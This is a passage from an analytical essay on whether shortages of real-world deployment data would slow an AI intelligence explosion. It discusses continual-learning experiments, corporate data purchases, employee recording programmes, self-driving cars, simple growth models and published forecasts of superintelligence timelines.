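where *N* is the number of copies that pool their experience for a month. Both constants are invented. One copy would fail 40% of its tasks, ten would fail about 20%, a thousand about 5%, and a million about 0.6%. The first thousand copies would remove 35 percentage points of failure, and the next 999,000 fewer than five.

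On these numbers, a developer could get most of the benefit from a thousand placements in each occupation, long before most firms had adopted the AI. But the last few percentage points can matter a great deal in long jobs. If a project has 20 steps and any failure ruins it, only 36% of projects succeed with a 5% failure rate per step, compared with 88% at a 0.6% failure rate. More placements also help the AI learn from rare problems. If a problem comes up once in 100,000 jobs, a thousand copies that do ten jobs each have only about a 10% chance of encountering it.

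### What happened when small models learned on the job

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small models through weeks of simulated work, and in a few cases through a year of it. In most experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", mainly to compare judges.

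When the model's work was judged by the shop's own score, its exam result rose from 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its exam result averaged 55 on day 7 but 27 on day 14. Five models that judged themselves after receiving the user's comments ran for a year. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6 and had fallen to 5 by the end.

Kongsilp then tried a separate judge that read only the user's request and reaction. Some simulated users were polite about failure, and one version of the judge counted this as approval. When a shopper who wanted loafers got nothing but thanked the model for trying, the judge gave the attempt full marks. Three of the five models with this judge collapsed after training on one to three such failures on their first night. A stricter version ignored any reaction that was not a clear verdict. Four of its five models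 scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to those trained on the true outcome. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They had been getting only about two lessons a day, and Kongsilp does not know why they declined.

Across 97 of the 14-day lives, models with more failures among their lessons generally finished with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Kongsilp acknowledges that the correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces little but failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 models with a separate judge, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those finished with a score of 3 or less. Only one of the other 13 finished below 28, and it had never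 learned from anything.

A second benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service. The simulated customers could not see the database that shows whether the model did what they asked, so they often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. The strict judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failed attempts. Over 30 days, the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 23% to 4%.

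The same model also got worse when all its lessons were correct, falling from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where it improved from 28% to 35%. On telecom tasks, which it never practised, it fell from 32% to 10%. The exams were small, but the results suggest that when experience from real use is pooled, a model that learns mainly from its most common or most successful work could lose other skills.

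Patel pictures an AI in late 2027 that works with someone for a week and keeps what it learned if that person gives it a thumbs-up. Kongsilp's results suggest that this would work much better with users who can check the AI's work than with users who can only say whether it looked good.

Two other experiments had more success. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models play two simple text games without telling them the rules. After playing, a model wrote notes on the general lessons, and self-distillation then trained it to play as though it still had the notes available. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, a 4-billion-parameter model won 7.5% of the time at first, 18.2% with its notes available, and 21.4% after the training. Using raw records of its games instead of the notes raised its win rate only to 7.8%. Repeating the cycle brought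 further gains, and a smaller model tested for forgetting kept nearly all its general ability to follow instructions.

On the other game, a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 7.3% to 31.1% using its own lessons, but only to 22.7% using those of a larger model. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies may have been beyond the smaller one's abilities. Copies of equal size might not have this problem when pooling lessons, but the lessons might also be less useful if the copies had diverged through different work.

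*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) compared updating a model's weights with giving it examples to read. An 8-billion-parameter model had to keep to a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. It went through 100 scenarios once each, though it could train repeatedly on its records of them. Without any learning, it kept to the rules 27.2% of the time. Giving it examples from earlier scenarios did not help (24.1%), but training it by self-distillation raised the rate to 75.2%. With this training, the model also lost about half as much of its earlier progress as it did when it relied on examples.

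This supports the saxophone argument, at least for a small model. It also counts against Patel's view that lasting updates need vast amounts of data, since 100 scenarios were enough. But the model may already have known how to refuse and only needed to do it more consistently. A program also checked every conversation, which would be impossible in many jobs. Similarly, a handful of correct lessons could produce a large gain in Kongsilp's shop because the model had to learn little more than to complete a purchase. When the true outcome was used as the judge, the share of tasks that ended in a purchase rose from 19% to 99%, but the products the model chose were no better matched to the requests.

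The leading models are far larger than any of these and much better at learning from their context, so notes may work much better for them. They may also be better judges of their own work. But forgetting could be a bigger problem for them, since Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that it gets worse as language models grow. None of the three experiments combined what separate copies had learned in different jobs, which is the step that Patel's scenario depends on most.

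### What companies offer now, and a possible substitute

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In May of that year, Anthropic released a preview of a feature called "dreaming". *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that looks through agents' past work between sessions for recurring mistakes and useful methods, then updates the notes that the agents share. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its tests with dreaming. Anthropic does not mention any change to the model's weights, only to the notes.

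Some experimental models do update their weights during use. S&P Global (2026) describes an NVIDIA method in which a model keeps training on a long text as it reads it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, thinks cruder methods may be enough. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as a person by 2032. Kokotajlo replied in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that his own date was the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to bring such advances much sooner. In the *AI 2027* scenario, developers add a round of training every week and later every day, with more and more of the data coming from the AI's real work. In December 2025 Kokotajlo added that learning from a fleet of agents might make up for how little a model learns from each example, and that large collections of notes, regular updates and quickly built RL environments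 might make up for the lack of true continual learning.

Kokotajlo was writing about automating AI research, where the agents already working inside a laboratory could serve as the fleet. A laboratory has no similar fleet doing nursing or sales work, so the same method would need outside users for those jobs.

### The incentive to release early

In predictions from August 2026, Patel considers how companies would behave if their models learned mainly from use. Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally since February but did not release it to the public until June. Under continual learning, he argues, that delay would mean four months of lost experience, and a competitor could overtake by releasing a slightly worse model sooner. He therefore expects companies to feel pressure to release their best models earlier. He also expects leads to widen, because the best model would attract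 the most work and learn the most from it.

In December 2025 Patel had predicted that no company would pull far ahead, partly because rivals would quickly copy any breakthrough in continual learning. The two predictions are compatible if rivals can copy the method but not the experience. Even so, diminishing returns would limit the advantage. In the invented example above, a company with ten times as many copies as its rival always has half the failure rate. With 10,000 copies against 1,000, the failure rates are 2.5% and 5%, but with a million against 100,000 they are 0.6% and 1.3%, a gap many customers might not notice. The lead would grow only if the better model kept attracting a larger share of the work.

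AI companies would also compete for permission to train their models on customers' sessions. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay suggests that they might offer discounts to businesses that agree and withhold their best models from those that don't. Businesses would have reason to hesitate, since leaving a provider would mean losing an AI with months of experience of how they work. Early release also leaves less time for safety tests, and companies would learn less from testing a model that changes every day. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead.

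If Forethought is right, laboratories could for a time have an incentive to delay public release. A laboratory that could reach superintelligence through its own research might prefer to use its scarce computing power for that research and keep its best model from competitors. The delay between internal use and public release may therefore be a clue to whether laboratories believe their models need feedback from real use. The clue would be ambiguous, because a company that needs revenue has reason to release early whether or not its models learn from customers, and a company worried about misuse has reason to wait.

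## How fast real-world data could be gathered, and what that does to the pace

If AI does need real-world data to become superhuman at most jobs, the time it takes to collect that data depends on how many people a developer can record at once, who can refuse to be recorded, and how soon the results of their work appear. Whether this wait would also stop progress from accelerating depends on whether it grows from one improvement to the next.

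### A million people for four months

Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in the same job would produce about 333 years of experience if they recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 700 hours each and 700,000 hours in total. If a person needs 10,000 hours to become good at the job, the recordings contain 70 times as much. That would be more than enough for an AI that learned as efficiently as a person, but too little for one that needed 100 times as much experience.

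Covering 1,000 occupations, slightly more than the US government's standard list contains, would take a million people and 700 million hours. Their employers already pay them to do the work, so the developer would only have to pay for the recording. A bonus of $50 an hour would come to $35,000 a person and $35 billion in total, a little less than Anthropic now spends on computing in a year. That bonus seems generous, since Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) gives typical pay for AI trainers as $20 to $200 an hour, and trainers have to do extra work for that pay. A bonus of $20 an hour would bring the total to $14 billion.

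The recordings would also be small enough to train on. If each hour became 100,000 tokens (another assumption), they would total 70 trillion tokens, and developers already train models on tens of trillions.

It is less certain that the recordings would teach a model much. Transformer reports that raw footage of experts at work is probably too unstructured for current training methods. Forethought answers that the AI learning from it would use much better methods and could cope with messy data as people do. Reed thinks failed attempts and other frictions would still add several years. If each round took four months to record and three months to process and learn from, and only the third round worked, the project would take 21 months. Covering a thousand occupations would take about as long as covering one, because their rounds could run in parallel.

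The 333 years of experience would also consist of four-month recordings, which are too short to show how longer work turns out. If a building project takes two years, the recordings would together cover every stage of such a project, but none would follow a decision through to its result. Some knowledge is also held only by the person in a particular job, and Forethought accepts that an AI would have to learn this more slowly, by shadowing that person.

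### Who would have to agree

Forethought's four-month estimate assumes that the whole world cooperates. A nurse might be happy to wear a camera for $35,000, but the hospital and the patients in the recordings would also have to agree. Laws on medical and personal data may add conditions. European data protection law, for example, restricts reusing personal data for a new purpose. Forethought doubts that such laws would cause much delay.

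Forethought takes more seriously the possibility that employers would refuse to share their know-how. A company's private know-how often protects it from competitors, and an AI developer that learned it could sell it to all of them. But Forethought argues that the developer could pay the company more than it ever expected to earn, perhaps in the developer's own shares, because the know-how would be worth far more across the whole economy.

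A company could more easily hold out for a very high price if few others had the same knowledge. If ten insurers all handle claims well, the developer needs only one or two of them, and an insurer that refuses may lose the sale to a rival. A company such as TSMC, whose know-how few others have, is in a much stronger position. Developers would therefore probably get data on common jobs quickly and data on rare, valuable ones slowly. Some chief executives might also refuse at any price because they want to keep running their own business.

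Forethought finds a second kind of deal more convincing. The developer trains a private version of its AI on one company's data and promises not to use it elsewhere. The company keeps its advantage and gets its work automated, although the AI learns more slowly than it would from many firms' data. The deal could still fail if the company doesn't trust the promise or its employees resist being replaced.

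If such private deals became the norm, AI could automate a great deal of work without any single model learning all of it. The economic effects would then arrive before superintelligence, whereas people usually expect capability to come first and adoption to follow. In competitive industries, Forethought expects companies to quickly stop resisting AI once one of them has adopted it. It is less clear what would make a public hospital or a school do the same.

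### What developers are buying already

Failed companies, which have no advantage left to protect, have become an important source of data. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) describes SimpleClosure, a firm that winds up start-ups. SimpleClosure began selling their code and internal records in April 2026 and has handled more than 150 deals. One founder received about $25,000 for his code and expects perhaps $15,000 more for the contents of his company's Slack, Google and other accounts. In August, Google paid $10 million for the records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, or less than two cents a message. The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds.

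Such archives can show how people solved a problem as well as what they decided. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. The employee's problem is described in a support ticket, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email gives the solution, and GitHub stores the code change. Archives also go back years, so they can connect a decision with its eventual result, which four months of recording often cannot. But they leave out most of what people say aloud or do with their hands. A failed company's records may also be a poor guide to strategy, though they are probably adequate for learning how to fix login problems.

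Brokers are now also offering healthy companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for their emails, documents and messages, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). At those prices, the records of 10,000 companies would cost between $3.5 billion and $18 billion. The brokers also cite more than $45 billion of spending on private data by AI laboratories, but they have a financial interest in the claim, and it is hard to reconcile with Transformer's estimate of billions a year for all outside data.

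The trade in company data is growing fast, although not every company will sell. Protege, which helps companies decide whether their data is fit to sell, has handled at least $100 million of deals this year, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, as 财联社 reports. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of Warmly, a start-up that had announced its sale to HubSpot eight days earlier, but Warmly's founder refused this and several similar approaches.

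In April 2026 Meta began logging the mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes of its US employees, with occasional screenshots for context, to train AI agents. An internal memo told staff that they could improve the models "simply by doing their daily work" (Ars Technica, *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use*, 2026). At first employees could not opt out on their work laptops, and more than 1,500 signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let them pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and allowed some to opt out (Tolomia, *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*, 2026). On 22 June it suspended the programme after discovering that anyone at the company had been able to read sensitive data (The Next Web, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, 2026). The programme was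 still suspended in September, and Meta was promising that it would be optional if it returned.

Meta had strong reasons to cooperate with its own AI team, yet its recording lasted only about two months. This casts doubt on Forethought's figure of four months, but the circumstances were unusually bad. Meta made the recording compulsory and, two days after it began, announced that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce. Volunteers paid a $35,000 bonus might be more willing to be recorded.

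Developers also ask individuals for their past work. OpenAI and a partner, Handshake AI, have asked contractors to upload real files from current and former jobs, along with the original requests, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. OpenAI provides a tool for removing confidential details, but contractors have to judge what is confidential, and much of the work may legally belong to a former employer.

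Consumer products are another source of data. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from consumer accounts unless users opted out, and would keep that data for up to five years. The change did not apply to business customers, who are still wary. Frawley (2026), in *AI vendors are relearning the oldest rule in the data business*, warns businesses that their data could soon improve their competitors' tools. In *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore*, the investor Tom Chavez (2026) recalls begging media companies two decades ago not to hand over their online advertising space. They assured him that everything would be fine, and he now hears the same from companies dealing with AI developers.

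No company has published a test that compares training on this kind of real-world data with the alternatives, so the prices are the main evidence of its value. Even if today's models learn little from the archives, later models that learn better could be trained on them. A developer can therefore start collecting before an intelligence explosion, and the months that Forethought and Reed argue about could overlap with the months it takes to automate research.

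### Self-driving cars and the speed of adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the need for real-world use limits AI much more severely than this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they distinguish progress in AI methods, such as language models, from the development of useful products and from their adoption. A new method can spread through research quickly, but a product has to work reliably for particular people, and its developers learn how to do that only as people use it.

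*AI as Normal Technology* uses self-driving cars as its main example. A better car can drive in more realistic conditions and so collect more realistic data, which engineers use to improve the car again. This resembles the loop in which AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. AlphaZero took hours, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each version could go beyond the driving of the previous one. In a slide presentation of the same name, Narayanan concludes that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing.

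Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar loops in every sector. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so some complex jobs may need a separate loop in each organisation. Privacy rules may prevent organisations from sharing what they learn. To go beyond existing human knowledge, AI would need experiments on people and institutions, and society will rightly limit the number of such experiments developers can run.

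Their example of a product that failed in use is a tool from Epic, a medical records company, that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This predicted the diagnosis very well in the test data, but in a hospital it helped only after the doctor already suspected sepsis. A closed laboratory could easily make the same mistake, but a trial in one hospital would have exposed it.

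Other jobs may not share all of the self-driving delay, because part of it came from having to prove that the cars were safe, rather than from teaching them to drive. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. If each car drove 60,000 miles a year, that would take 25 cars more than 160 years and 4,000 cars about one year. But nobody would allow 4,000 unproven cars on the road, so the first fleets had to be small and the evidence accumulated slowly.

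A better learning algorithm would not shorten that test by much, but it could produce a car that drove safely long before anyone could prove it. The capability would exist, and only its use would have to wait. For many office jobs, the proof would be much quicker. If one invoice in a hundred contains a mistake, a few hundred invoices are enough to tell a good system from a bad one, and the mistakes are seldom fatal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that tasks such as booking travel are less dangerous than driving, but think that mistakes are still serious enough to prevent agents from learning freely on real customers.

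Rare faults in self-driving cars can also stay hidden for a long time. Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers, according to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. Yet the company had to recall about 4,000 of them in 2026 because some drove into freeway construction zones. Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enters the real world*, finds it ridiculous that Waymo released cars that could not handle such a common situation. Waymo needed real roads to find the fault, but 13 incidents were enough to identify it, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May.

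Forethought makes the strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, which is that a better learner would need far less experience each time around the loop. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single breakthrough could make learning efficient in every setting, and point out that models already learn efficiently from their context, but only on some tasks. Even if separate loops are needed, they don't have to run one after another. A thousand companies could each teach an AI their own procedures during the same six months, even though privacy would stop those AIs from pooling their lessons.

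Most of their argument concerns economic effects. They say it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because benefits and harms come mainly from deployment. In remarks published by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan says he expects software suppliers eventually to write programs on the spot for each client. He thinks this change will take decades, for reasons unrelated to how fast AI improves.

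But they go further in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, where they argue that AI which improves its own design will not become superintelligent, because better design cannot overcome external obstacles. They also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, since people with AI tools keep getting more capable too. The self-driving case gives some support to the claim about external obstacles, but it doesn't show how long they would delay an AI that learns much better than the systems in those cars.

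### When data sets the growth rate

A simple equation shows what a shortage of data would do to the pace of improvement:

*dA/dt* = *A*^φ · *F*(*R*, *D*).

*A* is the AI's level of capability, and *dA/dt* is how fast it rises. *R* is research effort, *D* is the flow of useful data from deployment, and *F* combines the two. φ (phi) describes how existing capability affects further improvement. If φ is 0.5, an AI with four times the capability gains twice as much from the same research and data. Its percentage gain is half as large, so proportional progress gets harder as capability rises.

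The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. If it is below one, the scarcer input eventually sets the limit, just as a bakery with plenty of flour but six eggs can make only a few cakes. In that case, once automated researchers are plentiful, *F* depends almost entirely on *D*.

In that case, *A* grows at a proportional rate of *A*^(φ−1) × *D*, apart from a constant. This rate can hold steady only if *D* grows as fast as *A*^(1−φ). If *g*_D is the growth rate of the data, the long-run growth rate of capability is therefore

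*g*_A = *g*_D / (1 − φ).

With φ = 0.5, data has to grow only as fast as the square root of capability. So if data doubles every year, capability quadruples every year, or doubles every six months. Real use would set the pace, but the pace would still be fast. The shortage of data prevents further acceleration, where each doubling takes less time than the last.

By contrast, if a laboratory gets a fixed amount of new data each month and φ = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the next three take about 8, 12 and 17 months. This is close to Reed's picture of a sealed laboratory that makes less and less real progress.

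If research can easily replace data, for example by building good simulations, the shortage hardly matters. The AI itself does the research, so research effort grows with *A*. With φ = 0.5, *dA/dt* is then proportional to *A*^1.5, and each doubling takes only about 0.7 times as long as the last. This corresponds to an *r* of 1/(1 − φ), or two, well above the threshold of one. At an elasticity of exactly one, *F* is *R*^a × *D*^(1−a), and acceleration continues as long as *a*, the weight on research, is more than half.

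Nobody has measured the elasticity, and it probably varies a lot between skills. In mathematics, a proof checker can replace users almost completely. In AI research, the laboratory produces its own feedback, so *D* grows along with *R*. In drone warfare, it is hard to see what could replace reports from the front. A more realistic model would therefore have a separate equation for each skill, and progress could accelerate in some skills while a lack of data held it back in others.

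It is also hard to say how fast *D* would grow. Protege's sales more than tripled in a year, but revenue is a poor measure of information. If returns diminish as Patel expects, a tenfold rise in use might only double the rate of new lessons. The growth must also stop eventually, because there are only so many people to serve or record, but it wouldn't have to last long. If data doubled every year, capability would double ten times in five years. How impressive that would be depends on how capability is measured, because doubling the efficiency of AI software is not the same as doubling an AI's skill as a surgeon.

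The closest published analysis is Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), which considers a different constraint, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. However many engineers join a robot factory, they cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, carry out and test improvements in sequence. Trammell therefore treats research progress as limited by whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for dividing the work and combining the results.

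That model has three outcomes. If the technology for dividing work improves as fast as research effort grows, the explosion goes ahead at the usual pace. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the general level of technology, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Data could act in the same three ways, so a shortage of it might slow an explosion without stopping it, as in the middle case.

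### Constant delays and growing delays

Suppose AI has to go through a long series of improvements, where the first takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. Together they take less than 6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months, however many there are. If a shortage of data makes every improvement take 50% longer, that limit rises to 30 months, but each improvement still takes 0.7 times as long as the one before.

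Suppose the first step has no delay, but the delay factor grows by 50% at each later step. Each step then takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the one before, so progress no longer accelerates. The table shows the length of each step in months.

| Step | No delay | Constant 1.5-fold delay | Delay growing 1.5-fold per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
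| 4 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| First ten together | 19.4 | 29.2 | 75.5 |
| All steps together | 20 | 30 | no limit |

The growing delay gives the faster start, but by the tenth step the process has taken more than six years. The delay has to grow more than about 1.43-fold per step (1 ÷ 0.7) to end the acceleration. If it grew 1.2-fold, each step would still be shorter than the last, and the total would be 37.5 months.

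Forethought argues that the paradigm tax and the human-quality ceiling make every later step harder by about the same amount, and its case relies on delays of this constant kind. Delays in getting data from real use may behave differently, because part of the delay is waiting for results, and a clinical trial or a sales season takes about as long for a brilliant AI as for a mediocre one.

Waiting for real results adds a fixed time to each step instead of multiplying it. If every step in the example needed one extra month for results, the first ten would take 29.4 months, almost the same as with the constant 1.5-fold delay. But no later step could take less than a month, so progress would settle at a steady pace. If the results took a year, the first ten steps would take more than 11 years. Slow outcomes are therefore a much greater obstacle than the four months of recording in Forethought's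 example, at least for skills that an AI can improve only by seeing what happened.

The wait could also grow as AI gets better, because rarer mistakes take longer to find. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 jobs, a developer needs about 300 successes in a row. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000. If each step halved the failure rate, the number of jobs needed would double each time. With the same number of users, the wait would double too, so the number of users would have to double at each step to keep the wait the same. A small deployment is enough at the start, but whether improvement slows down later could depend on how fast deployment grows.

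This applies most to work where very rare failures matter, such as driving or medicine. An AI company could reduce the wait by studying near misses, or by using simulations to look for faults before they occur. Many superhuman abilities, such as picking start-ups, don't depend on extreme reliability.

### What the forecasts assume about data

In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, AI research speeds up as AI improves at two abilities in particular, coding and research taste. The model has no separate input for data. This amounts to assuming that data improves in proportion to algorithms, so in the model *D* from the equation above always keeps up and the shortage never arises.

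This is a reasonable simplification for AI research, because a laboratory can generate much of the data itself. It is a much bigger assumption for everything else. The model calculates when AI will surpass experts at nearly all tasks by converting research ability into general ability, and its makers call that conversion very rough. Reed and Forethought also disagree about whether research ability brings general ability with it.

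Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, has tried to account for data using his own judgement. At the end of 2025, his version of the model gave late 2030 as the median date for fully automated coding. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data bottlenecks. In August 2026 he still guessed that accounting for data in the model would make the dates somewhat later, especially if developers could not rely fully on synthetic data. He expects the later stages, however, to go faster than the model predicts, partly because AI will automate hardware production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out.

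Progress since then has mostly been faster than the model predicted. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. By November, Lifland and colleagues put the speedup at 1.7, based on METR's study of Anthropic. If data shortages were holding back AI research in 2026, other factors more than made up for them.

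The November update adds several simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives a superhuman AI researcher by July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on automation gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about their productivity gives mid-2028. None of these methods accounts for the amount of deployment data. This omission matters little for the date of an AI researcher but a good deal more for the group's forecast of when AI will surpass experts at virtually everything.

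The update also includes a toy model from Forethought's Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in around a year if AI software can keep accelerating its own progress. Forethought would expect data bottlenecks to double that at most, to two years, and learning most of the work in competitive industries would take up to another year. If the explosion began at the end of 2027, AI would be broadly competent by the end of 2030 at the latest, well before most of the dates sceptics of a fast explosion have in mind. This timeline also fits Patel's expectation of superintelligence by 2030.

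Reed's several extra years would follow if developers had to repeat slow rounds of data collection, or if the holders of the best data refused to sell. The AI Futures Project's earliest dates allow for neither. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in September 2027 and AI surpassed experts at all white-collar work before 2028, there would not be time for even one four-month round of recording in between. To meet those dates, either the researcher's skills would have to carry over to other jobs with very little new data, or the company would need to have collected the data already.
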